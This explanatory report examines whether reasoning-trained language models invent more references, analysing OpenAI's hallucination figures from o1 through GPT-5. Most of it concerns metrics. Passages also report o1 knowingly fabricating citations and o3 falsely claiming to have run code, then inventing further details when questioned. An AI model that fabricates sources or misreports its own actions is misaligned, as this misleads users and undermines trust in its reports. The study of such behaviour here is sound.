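# Whether reinforcement learning for reasoning makes language models invent more references

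## What is being asked, and what would count as an answer?

A large language model is a program that generates text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. When someone asks a chatbot for a scientific paper or a court case on some point, it usually supplies one, but sometimes the paper or case does not exist. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations, and invented references are among the oldest known kinds. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) summarises work by Walters and Wilder, who checked 636 references from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by hand and found that the fabricated ones often combined real authors' names with fictitious titles.

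Since late 2024 the leading developers have moved to reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. The models learn to do this largely through reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. In April 2025 OpenAI published results for a new reasoning model called o3. On PersonQA, an OpenAI test about people, o3 had a hallucination rate of 0.33, compared with 0.16 for the earlier o1. The programmer Simon Willison called the increase interesting but hardly worth dozens of headlines, while many readers concluded that training models to reason makes them invent more. The question here is whether that holds for references when a model works closed-book, relying on what it learned in training, without search or documents.

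### Three ways for a reference to be wrong

In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots, without web search, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", Carnegie Mellon, 2002; DeepSeek answered "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", Harvard, 2005; and Meta's Llama answered "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", MIT, 2007. The real dissertation dates from 2001, and all three titles were wrong, though each was plausible for a machine-learning researcher. Only the DeepSeek model, R1, was a reasoning model, so reasoning training did not create the problem, but at most makes it more common.

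Kalai did write a dissertation, so these answers could be called references to a real work under the wrong title. Most counts are based on the title instead. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, searched four bibliographic indexes for every title a model gave and classed a reference as fabricated when no indexed paper matched. A fabricated reference here means one that points to a work that does not exist. The classification depends partly on how closely titles must match. Topaz and colleagues required a title similarity of at least 0.90 and then checked each candidate by hand, whereas *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) set its threshold at 0.85 and found many invented titles that were near-paraphrases of real ones. A real but unindexed paper would also count as fabricated.

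A metadata error differs from an invented reference in that the work exists, but the author, year, journal or identifier is wrong. One model in the test by Topaz and colleagues gave the exact title of a cardiovascular study with the PubMed number of an orthodontics paper. More often, a model got the first author right and invented the coauthors. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named a real paper with a working identifier about equally often (77.6% and 76.6% of responses), but within those references Opus had the author list right 78.7% of the time and Sonnet 28.7%. Counting both kinds of failure together as "hallucinated citations" would hide this difference.

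The remaining case is a real work, correctly described, that does not support the claim. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) calls this content corruption. An index lookup cannot catch it because someone has to read the paper. Topaz and colleagues did not test for it. It also rarely appears in collections of bad citations. Ansari, whose results appear in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), sorted 100 fabricated citations from papers at the 2025 NeurIPS conference and classified 66 as total fabrication, 27 as partly corrupted details and only one as a purely semantic failure. But Ansari started from citations already identified as fabricated, so that single case is weak evidence of how common unsupported claims are. The evidence on reasoning models concerns fabrication and, to a lesser extent, metadata errors.

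### How developers train a reasoning model

Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer repeatedly adjusts the model to better predict the next word in an enormous body of text. *Olmo 3*, by Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining text for the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 family of open models (a token is a word or a piece of one). None of this text is labeled true or false. According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the model gets only positive examples of fluent language. Such training is good at teaching regular patterns like the format of a reference, but the names of the eight people who wrote a particular paper don't follow a regular pattern.

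Post-training turns the result into an assistant. Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and often add a round of training on pairs of better and worse answers. Reasoning models then go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem with a known answer, typically several times. A program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise, and the model is then updated to make the rewarded attempts more likely. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) contrasts this with the older reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second model trained on people's preferences assigns the reward.

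Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek ran a pure version of the procedure, described in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. They told a pretrained model to write its reasoning before its answer, and rewarded correct answers in the required format without constraining the content of the reasoning. The share of problems it solved from a hard school mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its reasoning grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens per problem. Developers call everything the model generates before its final answer "thinking".

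DeepSeek trained for reasoning on tasks such as mathematics and code, and Olmo 3's developers added instruction-following and general chat. Neither lists recalling bibliographies as a target, so any effect on references would be a side effect. The makers of the most widely used commercial models do not publish their recipes in this detail. The check covers only the final answer, so a false statement partway through the reasoning is not penalized if that answer matches the key.

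Thinking and reinforcement learning usually occur together, but either can occur without the other. Some models let the user switch thinking off, and the effects of the training remain. A prompt such as "Let's think step by step" can elicit intermediate reasoning from a model that never had this training, and DeepSeek also trained smaller models to imitate its model's reasoning.

### Right, wrong and abstained

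Most later work borrows its scoring scheme from SimpleQA, OpenAI's public test of 4,326 short factual questions. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) sort every response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A response counts as not attempted, or an abstention, if the model says "I don't know" or tells the user to look it up, and makes no false claim.

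With three outcomes, there are two natural ways to measure how often a model is wrong, and one can rise while the other falls. In this made-up example, a developer asks a model the same 100 questions before and after some new training.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 30 | 55 |
| Wrong | 20 | 30 |
| Abstained | 50 | 15 |
| Hallucination rate (wrong ÷ all questions) | 20% | 30% |
| Error rate among answers (wrong ÷ answers given) | 40% | 35% |

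The model now gives 50% more false answers, but any given answer is more likely to be true. The hallucination rate equals the error rate among answers multiplied by the share of questions the model answers, so it can rise because a larger share of the answers are wrong or because the model answers more questions. In the invented example, the model answers 35 more questions and gets 10 of them wrong. That is a lower error rate than on the first 50, so the error rate among all its answers falls. Normally one would expect it to rise, since the questions a model used to decline should be harder.

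Real results show the same effect. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate in the study by Topaz and colleagues, 10.2% of all responses, but it declined 52.1% of the requests, and 21.3% of the references it gave were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which seldom or never declined, fabricated 13.0% of the time, so Opus 4.8 does better as a share of all responses but worse as a share of references given. Accuracy alone can be just as misleading. OpenAI reports that its small reasoning model o4-mini was slightly more accurate on SimpleQA than the later gpt-5-thinking-mini, at 24% versus 22%, but it was also wrong far more often, at 75% versus 26%. The newer model abstained on 52% of the questions and the older one on 1%.

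Someone deciding whether to trust a reference needs the error rate among answers, while the hallucination rate is the relevant measure for anyone worried about how many false references enter the literature. Read literally, "reasoning models invent more references" is a claim about the hallucination rate, but people who repeat it often seem to mean that the references have become less reliable.

Measured abstention rates also depend on the grader and the prompt. In most tests a grader, usually another language model, reads each reply and judges whether it contains an answer. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) compared two such graders on about 3,300 replies and found that they agreed on what counted as abstention 97.5% of the time, which is enough to detect large differences in abstention rates but not small ones. The prompt matters more. In *SimpleQA Verified*, as run by Epoch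 AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the prompt tells models that they are playing a guessing game with no penalty for being wrong. A low abstention rate under that prompt reflects instruction-following as much as overconfidence.

### What "confident" can mean

Press reports and papers both describe invented references as confident errors, but "confident" can mean at least three things. One is that the text contains no hedge. Another is only that the model did not abstain. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test on Australian clinical policy, uses this second meaning and defines a confident error as a wrong answer with no decline. Similarly, SimpleQA marks a reply as incorrect if it names the right footballer and adds that another may have scored too, "but I am not totally sure", just as it would a flat false statement. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*,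 a later version of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, calls the division into right, wrong and abstained deliberately simple and leaves the handling of phrases like "I would guess" to future tests.

The third meaning is a high stated probability. Wei and colleagues asked models for a best guess and a percentage for their confidence in it. A model is well calibrated if about three quarters of the answers it marks 75% are right, for example. All the models they tested overstated their confidence. The researchers also asked each question 100 times and used the frequency of the most common answer as a second measure of confidence. By that measure, o1-preview, an early reasoning model, was close to calibrated. So a model can overstate its confidence even when the frequency of its answers is fairly well calibrated. A finding that reinforcement learning makes models "more confident" is ambiguous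 unless we know which of these changed.

### Four comparisons that people run together

Because the claim is about the effect of a training stage, a direct test would ask the same model for the same references just before and just after reinforcement learning, without search, and classify the replies by the same rules. Few outsiders can do this with a commercial model, but they can with Olmo 3, because its developers released checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from every stage. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) used them to make this kind of comparison for another behaviour, the pursuit of instrumental goals such as gaining power. It ran 16 checkpoints, 14 of them from during or after reinforcement learning, on the same 76 tasks with the same scoring. The same design could be used with bibliographic requests in place of those tasks.

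Even a before-and-after comparison can't show whether hallucination changed if it records only correct answers. Guo and colleagues list SimpleQA results at each stage of DeepSeek-R1's training. The share of correct answers rose from 17.8% to 28.2% over the first stage of reinforcement learning, fell to 24.9% after more supervised fine-tuning, and rose to 30.1% over the last stage, which mixed reasoning problems with general-purpose data. These results are encouraging about recall, but they don't separate wrong answers from abstentions, so the hallucination rate could have risen or fallen. Researchers who have measured hallucination itself disagree. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) cites one group that found fewer hallucinations after supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, and another that often found more.

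Switching thinking on and off in one finished model addresses the narrower question of how the generated reasoning affects the answer. The comparison is clean because the model is otherwise identical, but both conditions come after reinforcement learning. If the model invents as many references with thinking off as with it on, the training may still have raised the number in both conditions. The most informative design would test the model before and after training, each time with and without thinking.

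Comparing an older product with a newer one, such as o1 with o3, is the weakest test of the claim and the source of most of the public argument. Between two releases, a company may change the pretraining text, the size of the model, every stage of post-training and the instructions about when to decline to answer. Such comparisons have also given conflicting results. Wrong answers on SimpleQA fell from 60.8% of questions with GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, to 48.1% with o1-preview, which is, while abstentions rose from 1.0% to 9.2%. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) suggested that the reasoning models might be using their extra thinking to recognise what they did not know. The o3 figure alone therefore doesn't prove that reasoning training causes hallucination, because the same kind of evidence had suggested the opposite a few months earlier.

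Finally, the effect of model size can be confused with the effect of reasoning training, because companies sell many reasoning models in "mini" versions. Smaller models store fewer facts. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the questions correctly and GPT-4o-mini 8.6%, while o1-preview answered 42.7% and o1-mini 8.1%. The gap between large and small models is about the same with and without reasoning training, and far larger than the gap between reasoning and non-reasoning models of similar rank. Size may therefore explain much of the difference if o4-mini hallucinates more than o1.

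### Why tests of general facts are indirect evidence

Much of the best-known evidence comes from PersonQA and SimpleQA, but neither tests references. SimpleQA's answers are 32.8% dates, 24.1% people and 15.3% numbers, and Wikipedia is a source for about 3,500 of its 4,326 questions. A correct reference needs a title, authors in order, journal, year and identifier that all belong to the same publication. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* describes fabricated references in which every field looks right on its own but the combination matches no publication. A model could therefore improve at single facts and still get references wrong. Wei and colleagues, who created SimpleQA, leave open whether accuracy on short answers carries over to long responses full of facts.

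References are in one respect easier than SimpleQA questions, which each have exactly one right answer. A request for "a paper on this" may have dozens, and a model can answer with whichever real paper it reproduces best. Publications also appear repeatedly on web pages, in CVs and in other papers' bibliographies, whereas an obscure person's birthday may appear in print only once. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* would therefore predict few errors on references, but it acknowledges that they have been a prominent source of hallucinations.

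A higher hallucination rate on PersonQA is a reason to look for a rise in invented references, but it doesn't measure one. It is hard for outsiders to judge how strong a reason it is. In its system card for o3 (the safety document that accompanies a release), OpenAI describes PersonQA as questions and publicly available facts about people, and says only that the hallucination rate checks how often the model hallucinated. Willison could find no further details of the test, so outsiders can't tell whether its questions resemble a request for an author list.

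## What did the rise from o1 to o3 show?

The argument started with figures from a half-page discussion of hallucinations in the *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (OpenAI, April 16, 2025), which compares the two new models with o1 on PersonQA and SimpleQA. The accuracy and hallucination rates below are OpenAI's. The last two columns are calculated from those rates, assuming that both are shares of all questions.

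| Test | Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Questions answered | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | o1 | 0.47 | 0.16 | 63% | 25% |
| PersonQA | o3 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 92% | 36% |
| PersonQA | o4-mini | 0.36 | 0.48 | 84% | 57% |
| SimpleQA | o1 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 91% | 48% |
| SimpleQA | o3 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 100% | 51% |
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 0.20 | 0.79 | 99% | 80% |

OpenAI had expected o4-mini to do badly on PersonQA, because smaller models know less about the world and tend to hallucinate more. It explained o3's result by saying that the model "tends to make more claims overall", which increases the number of both accurate and inaccurate claims. It described this effect as minor on SimpleQA and more pronounced on PersonQA, and said more research was needed to understand the cause.

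### Answering more and erring more

OpenAI's wording leaves unclear whether the hallucination rate is a share of all questions or only of those the model answered. It describes both PersonQA and SimpleQA as measuring accuracy on attempted answers, which would leave abstentions out. But if the accuracy and hallucination figures both left them out, they would add up to 1, and o1's PersonQA figures add up to 0.63. For SimpleQA, the hallucination rate must be a share of all questions. Wei and colleagues' published breakdown shows o1-mini wrong on 63.4% of all questions, which is 89% of those it answered, and OpenAI's card for o1 gives o1-mini a hallucination rate of 0.60. Outsiders can't repeat this check for PersonQA, but OpenAI uses the same two labels for both tests in the same table, so they probably mean the same thing. If the PersonQA hallucination rate were a share of answers instead,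 o3 would look worse, since the error rate among answers would have doubled from o1's 16% to 33%.

On the more likely reading, out of every 100 PersonQA questions, o1 answered 63 and got 16 of them wrong, while o3 answered 92 and got 33 wrong. o3 gave 1.46 times as many answers, and its answers were wrong 1.41 times as often, so the two increases contributed about equally to the doubling in wrong answers. If o3 had answered its 92 questions with o1's error rate, it would have gotten about 23 wrong.

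About half of the rise comes directly from answering more questions. The other half could reflect a loss of reliability, or it could arise because the extra questions were harder. If o3 did exactly as well as o1 on the 63 questions that o1 answered, then it got 12 right and 17 wrong on the other 29 it answered. An error rate of 59% on those 29 wouldn't be surprising, since o1 presumably declined the questions it was least likely to get right. The published totals therefore fit a model that is at least as reliable as o1 on the questions o1 answered, but that rarely declines to answer. They also fit a model that became less reliable on those questions. Telling these apart would require comparing the two models on the questions that both answered, and OpenAI has not published results question by question.

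About one in four of o1's answers was wrong, compared with more than one in three of o3's. A user who sees only the answers is therefore more likely to get a wrong one from o3, whatever the reason for the increase.

SimpleQA left much less room for such a change, because o1 already answered 91% of its questions. o3 answered practically all of them, giving two more right answers and seven more wrong ones per hundred questions. "Minor" seems a fair description of the increase in the hallucination rate from 0.44 to 0.51, which is not much bigger than the difference between two of OpenAI's own measurements of o1-preview. Wei and colleagues found that model wrong on 48.1% of SimpleQA questions, while the o1 card puts the figure at 44%.

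o3 almost certainly could not search the web during these tests, though OpenAI doesn't say so alongside the results. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) at Google built SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version of the test with 1,000 questions. They report nearly perfect scores for models with tools. Without tools, o3 got 51.6% right, close to the 49% OpenAI reported.

Their results also bear on whether reasoning training makes a model answer almost every question. o3 answered 99.3% of the questions, and so did GPT-4.1, a non-reasoning model that OpenAI released the same week. Of those answers, 48% were wrong for o3 and 60% for GPT-4.1. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 answered only 35.5% of the questions. Answering almost every question was thus already normal for OpenAI's models without reasoning training, and o1 was the exception.

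### The first reasoning models hallucinated less

Four months before o3, the *OpenAI o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024) reported results for o1 and GPT-4o on the same two tests. Like o1-preview, o1 did better than GPT-4o, with higher accuracy and a lower hallucination rate on both tests. On SimpleQA, its accuracy was 0.47 against GPT-4o's 0.38, and its hallucination rate was 0.44 against 0.61.

The SimpleQA gap may slightly overstate o1's advantage over GPT-4o. The question writers kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI models was wrong, and for most of the writing period all four came from versions of GPT-4. This makes the test especially hard for GPT-4o, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge.

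OpenAI's PersonQA results are more complete because they cover more models. The table below adds o3-mini and GPT-4.5, a large non-reasoning model from February 2025. The o3-mini scores come from the *OpenAI o3-mini System Card* (OpenAI, January 2025), and the GPT-4.5 scores come from DeepLearning.AI's article *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big*. The last two columns are again calculated from the others.

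| Model | Reasoning model? | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Questions answered | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 0.50 | 0.30 | 80% | 38% |
| o1 (December 2024) | Yes | 0.55 | 0.20 | 75% | 27% |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 0.28 | 0.52 | 80% | 65% |
| o1-mini | Yes | 0.20 | 0.27 | 47% | 57% |
| o3-mini | Yes | 0.22 | 0.15 | 37% | 41% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 0.78 | 0.19 | 97% | 20% |

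DeepLearning.AI's article gives GPT-4o an accuracy of 28% and a hallucination rate of 0.52. The o1 system card lists those figures for GPT-4o-mini, so the article probably mislabeled them, and the table uses the card's figures.

o1 answered slightly fewer questions than GPT-4o and was wrong less often when it did answer. o1-mini got there mostly by abstaining. It gave fewer correct answers than GPT-4o-mini, but it declined more than half of the questions, and its hallucination rate was about half as high. OpenAI concluded that its reasoning models hallucinated less than their non-reasoning counterparts, and added that it needed to do more work on subjects the tests did not cover, such as chemistry.

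o3 looks less like a decline when compared with GPT-4o instead of o1. Its PersonQA hallucination rate of 0.33 is slightly above GPT-4o's 0.30, but its error rate among answers, 36%, is slightly below GPT-4o's 38%. o3 was less cautious than o1 and roughly as reliable as GPT-4o, while answering more questions than GPT-4o did. On SimpleQA, it still did clearly better than GPT-4o.

GPT-4.5 complicates OpenAI's explanation. It answered 97% of PersonQA questions, more than o3, but only a fifth of its answers were wrong. A model that knows more of the answers can answer almost everything with fewer errors. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* attributes lower hallucination rates to scaling up unsupervised learning (pretraining). The SimpleQA results in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* are consistent with this: GPT-4.5 was right on 62.5% of questions and wrong on 37.1%. These results don't show what reasoning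 training would have done to GPT-4.5, but they suggest that what a model learns in pretraining strongly affects its scores on these tests.

### Why small size does not explain o4-mini

Small models plausibly know less, but knowing less doesn't always lead to a higher hallucination rate. o3-mini, which OpenAI released less than three months before o4-mini, answered even fewer PersonQA questions correctly, yet its hallucination rate was 0.15, lower than that of the full-sized o1. The rate was low because o3-mini answered only about 37% of the questions, and 41% of the answers it gave were wrong.

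The comparison between o1-mini and o4-mini is clearer. The hallucination rate on PersonQA rose from 0.27 to 0.48 because o4-mini answered more of the questions, 84% compared with 47% for o1-mini. The error rate among answers was 57% for both models. On SimpleQA, o1-mini was wrong on 60% of all questions and o4-mini on 79%, but the error rate among answers fell from about 90% to 80%.

Most of the variation among the small models comes from how often they answer, which differs between tests as well as between models. o3-mini declined nearly two thirds of PersonQA's questions, but in OpenAI's results for GPT-4.5's release it was right on 15% of SimpleQA's questions and wrong on 80.3%, so it declined fewer than one in twenty there. o1 also declined more often on PersonQA than on SimpleQA. OpenAI may have trained the models to be more careful with questions about people, since developers have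 reasons to avoid false statements about them, but it doesn't discuss the gap. The gap matters for references because a request for a paper on some topic is not a question about a person. If o1's caution was partly specific to people, its disappearance in o3 might have had little effect on citations.

### The older model's score also moved

o1 had a PersonQA accuracy of 0.55 and a hallucination rate of 0.20 in December 2024, and 0.47 and 0.16 in April 2025. OpenAI explains in the later card that figures for models already in use come from their latest versions and may differ from those it published at launch.

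The test could also have changed, but there is some evidence against that. OpenAI reported nearly identical PersonQA scores for GPT-4o-mini and o1-mini in December and January, and identical SimpleQA scores for o1 in December and April. An update that made o1 more reluctant to answer questions about people would fit all of this. The share of PersonQA questions it answered fell from 75% to 63%, while the error rate among its answers changed little, from 27% to 25%.

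Measured against o1 as OpenAI first released it, o3's hallucination rate rose by about two thirds, rather than doubling. Updates to one product, without a new generation of reasoning model, shifted the share of questions answered by 12 points, compared with a 29-point difference between o1 and o3 in April.

### Invented references and invented actions

The o1 card also reports a check for deception that bears more directly on references than either test, though few people cited it in the argument about o3. OpenAI had GPT-4o read the chains of thought and final answers from about 100,000 synthetic ChatGPT prompts. GPT-4o flagged 0.17% of the responses as deceptive. OpenAI classed 43 of the flagged responses, or 0.04% of the total, as "intentional hallucinations", meaning that the model made something up and its chain of thought contained evidence that it knew this. These occurred mainly when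 a user asked for references to articles, books or websites, which the model could not check without internet access.

In one example, a user who had been discussing detectors asked for papers on the problem. The model cited a paper by Souza and Santos on X-ray optics, with a year, volume and page numbers in the *Journal of Synchrotron Radiation*, and then gave three more references. OpenAI searched briefly for the first paper and could not find it.

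The 0.04% is not a rate of fabricated references. Most of the prompts presumably did not ask for references, and the monitor checked for signs of awareness, so it had no basis for flagging an invented paper that the model's reasoning treated as real. OpenAI also gives no figure for GPT-4o, which has no chain of thought to read. The finding does show that o1 invented references even though it hallucinated less than GPT-4o on both factual tests.

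*Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, published by the nonprofit research lab Transluce in April 2025, describes a related problem. In some conversations, o3 said it had run computer code although it had no tool for doing so. When users questioned the results, o3 often defended the claim by inventing more details, and in one case it said it had done the computation on a laptop outside ChatGPT. Transluce also found that OpenAI's reasoning models made false claims of this kind more often than its GPT models did.

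Some of the causes Transluce proposed apply to any chatbot, such as ordinary hallucination and a tendency to go along with the user's assumptions. Others are specific to reasoning models. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct final answers does not reward a model for admitting that it cannot solve a problem. OpenAI's models also lose access to their earlier chains of thought as a conversation continues, so when a user asks how a model reached an answer, it may have no record of its reasoning and make up a plausible account. Transluce offered these as hypotheses and did not test them by changing the training.

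The lost chain of thought could explain why o3 invents an account of its own past actions, but not why it answers a single factual question wrongly or gives a false reference in its first reply. The argument about rewards could apply to references, but it would also apply to o1, which declined more than a third of PersonQA's questions.

### How people read the figures at the time

The first headlines relied on PersonQA alone. The version of the card that Willison (2025) quoted on April 21 has no SimpleQA results and no remark that the effect on SimpleQA was minor; OpenAI added both later. By May, reporters had both sets of figures. *AI is getting more powerful, but its hallucinations are getting worse* (2025), a New York Times report republished in The Star, said that the newest reasoning systems were producing more errors and that hallucination rates on one test had reached 79%. That figure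 is o4-mini's result on SimpleQA, a test built from questions that OpenAI's models got wrong, so it is a poor guide to how often a chatbot is wrong in everyday use.

The report also drew on a different test by Vectara, a company that builds AI tools for businesses. Vectara gives a model a news article to summarize and checks whether the summary contains anything that isn't in the article. OpenAI and Google had brought the share of such summaries down to 1% or 2%, but o3 scored 6.8% and DeepSeek's R1 14.3%. Because the model is given the article, a poor memory for obscure facts can't easily explain those results. They are some evidence that reasoning models add unsupported material for other reasons, but they don't measure what happens when a model has to recall a source.

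OpenAI spokesperson Gaby Raila told the Times that hallucinations are "not inherently more prevalent in reasoning models" and confirmed that the company was working to reduce the higher rates in o3 and o4-mini. The December figures support the first claim.

Outside researchers offered two explanations. Laura Perez-Beltrachini of the University of Edinburgh suggested that systems trained this way focus on one task and start forgetting others. The o3 results show no sign of forgetting, since o3 answered more questions correctly than o1 on both tests, although some of that gain must come from attempting more questions. The other explanation in the report was that a model can make an error at every step of its reasoning and that these errors accumulate. PersonQA and SimpleQA record only final answers, so their results are not evidence for or against this explanation.

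A researcher named Sanders disputed the Times report in Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025), saying that o3 hallucinates more because "it's going to take more swings at the plate". Sanders was describing a model that guesses repeatedly within one problem until it has a satisfactory answer. OpenAI's similar explanation was that the model makes more claims, and the published figures show only this effect.

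Early users also complained about o3. Zvi Mowshowitz collected some of their reactions in *o3 Is a Lying Liar*. One came from Peter Wildeford, who found o3 smarter than any other model he had used but disliked that it tried "to sneak fabricated info" into his email drafts. Such reports are a reason to take the problem seriously, but they don't show how often o3 fabricates information, and people who had no trouble with it had less reason to write about it.

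### What the comparison cannot isolate

All of these calculations are uncertain because OpenAI has not published key details of PersonQA. It has not said how many questions the test contains, so readers can't work out a margin of error. Nor has it explained how it grades an answer that gets the main fact right but adds a false detail. If such an answer counted as both accurate and hallucinated, adding the two rates would overstate how many questions o3 answered, and "more claims" might partly mean longer answers. On SimpleQA, the two rates add up to at most 1 for every model, which is consistent with counting each answer only once, but nobody outside OpenAI can confirm that PersonQA works the same way.

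Even a published test would leave a larger problem, because o1 and o3 are both reasoning models. The rise between them can't show what happens when a developer adds reasoning training to a model that had none. In the closest comparisons to that case, GPT-4o with o1 and GPT-4o-mini with o1-mini, the reasoning model had the lower hallucination rate.

The rise could still reflect more reinforcement learning, or a different kind. In Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3*, Nathan Lambert points out that developers trained the first reasoning models mainly to get mathematics and code right, whereas OpenAI also trained o3 to use tools to find and manipulate information. o3 can't use those tools in a closed-book test. A model trained to look things up might have had less practice at recognising when its memory is not good enough, though no one has shown that this happened with o3. OpenAI has published no results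 that separate the effect of the new kind of training from the effects of whatever else it changed between the two releases.

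## Did GPT-5 and later models reverse the rise?

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, less than four months after o3. In ChatGPT, GPT-5 includes a router that sends most questions to gpt-5-main, a fast non-reasoning model, and harder ones to gpt-5-thinking, a reasoning model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) treats gpt-5-thinking as the successor to o3 and gpt-5-main as the successor to GPT-4o. It reports large falls in hallucination on long answers and a small one on short questions. Its discussion of hallucinations includes no PersonQA result, so it doesn't directly show whether the rate that doubled from o1 to o3 on that test has since fallen.

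### Conversations with search

The headline figure from the launch was that GPT-5's responses, when it is thinking, are about 80% less likely than o3's to contain a factual error. In *Introducing GPT-5*, OpenAI attaches a condition to it: the models could search the web. The company took prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, and a language model with web access picked out the factual claims in each reply and looked for major and minor errors. OpenAI's chart gives these results:

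| Model | Reasoning model? | False claims (share of all claims) | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | Yes | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | Yes | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | No | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | No | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The number of false claims per response fell from about 1.1 with o3 to 0.3 with gpt-5-thinking. Writing less explains little of this drop, since the figures imply that the total number of claims per response fell only from roughly 8.8 to about 7.5.

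Human checkers agreed with the automatic grader on 75% of claims. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to catch more errors than the people did. The disagreements make the absolute rates uncertain. But the same grader scored all four models, and it would have to be badly biased to produce a nearly threefold gap between o3 and its successor.

With search available, o3 was about as reliable as GPT-4o. This is relevant to ordinary ChatGPT use, but it is little evidence of what either model can recall without search.

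### Long answers from memory

LongFact and FActScore are more useful for that purpose because OpenAI ran both with and without browsing. Both are public sets of questions that call for long replies. LongFact asks about specific objects, such as people or places, or about broad concepts, while FActScore asks for biographies of notable people. OpenAI used o3 to list every relevant factual claim in a reply, then look the claims up on the web in groups of ten and mark each one true, false or unsure. The hallucination rate is the share of claims that are wrong, so it has a different denominator from the rate on SimpleQA.

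The table below combines OpenAI's chart for browsing off with its chart for browsing on, which leaves out the two non-reasoning models.

| Model | Reasoning model? | LongFact concepts, no browsing | LongFact objects, no browsing | FActScore, no browsing | FActScore, browsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | Yes | 1.1% | 1.4% | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | Yes | 0.9% | 1.8% | 3.7% | 1.0% |
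| gpt-5-thinking-nano | Yes | 0.9% | 3.1% | 7.8% | 2.1% |
| o3 | Yes | 5.9% | 7.9% | 24.2% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | Yes | 2.3% | 9.6% | 37.7% | 5.1% |
| gpt-5-main | No | 0.8% | 1.3% | 6.9% | |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.9% | 1.1% | 5.6% | |

The charts name the models only in their keys, so this table matches bars to models by their order in the key. A labeled table in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) supports the match. It lists o3 at 23.5% and o4-mini at 38.7% on FActScore without search. It doesn't include GPT-4o or gpt-5-main, but both of their bars are far below o3's, so mixing up the two would change nothing important.

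When the models worked from memory, about one claim in four in o3's biographies was false, compared with about one in eighteen in GPT-4o's. This is the closest comparison between reasoning and non-reasoning models in the card, and it supports the popular view that reasoning models invent more. In the developers' table, the non-reasoning GPT-4.1 also had a lower rate than o3, at 6.7%, and GPT-4.1 mini had 10.9% compared with o4-mini's 38.7%. The pattern is the same on LongFact, at lower rates.

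Weaker memory is an unlikely explanation, since o3 gets more SimpleQA questions right than GPT-4o does. A better candidate is that a model writing a biography chooses which facts to include, whereas a SimpleQA question determines which fact it must supply. In a biography, it can keep to well-known facts or add exact dates, middle names and minor appointments. A model that includes more obscure details will have a higher share of false claims even if its memory is just as good. OpenAI doesn't report how many claims each model made on these tests or how obscure they were, so this remains a guess. A model asked for references can also choose which works to cite, but it must then give specific authors and a year for each.

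gpt-5-thinking shows that a reasoning model need not behave like o3. OpenAI trained it to reason through reinforcement learning too, and only 3.7% of the claims in its biographies were false, lower than the figure for either non-reasoning model. The margin over GPT-4o is thin. The developers' table has GPT-5 at 2.8% on the same test, so two measurements of what should be the same model differ by almost a point, and the lead over GPT-4o is only two. On LongFact, gpt-5-thinking did about as well as GPT-4o or slightly worse. The safest reading is that GPT-5 brought OpenAI's reasoning models back to roughly the level of its non-reasoning ones.

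It is less clear whether GPT-5's improvement reversed a rise, because OpenAI compares GPT-5 with o3 and o4-mini on these tests, not with o1. If a quarter of the claims in o1's biographies were also false, GPT-5 fixed a problem that existed before o3 and o4-mini.

### A smaller fall on short questions

On SimpleQA without web access, the fall was much smaller. The last column is calculated from the two rates that OpenAI gives.

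| Model | Reasoning model? | Accuracy | Hallucination rate (share of all questions) | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | Yes | 0.55 | 0.40 | 42% |
| o3 | Yes | 0.54 | 0.46 | 46% |
| gpt-5-main | No | 0.46 | 0.47 | 51% |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.44 | 0.52 | 54% |

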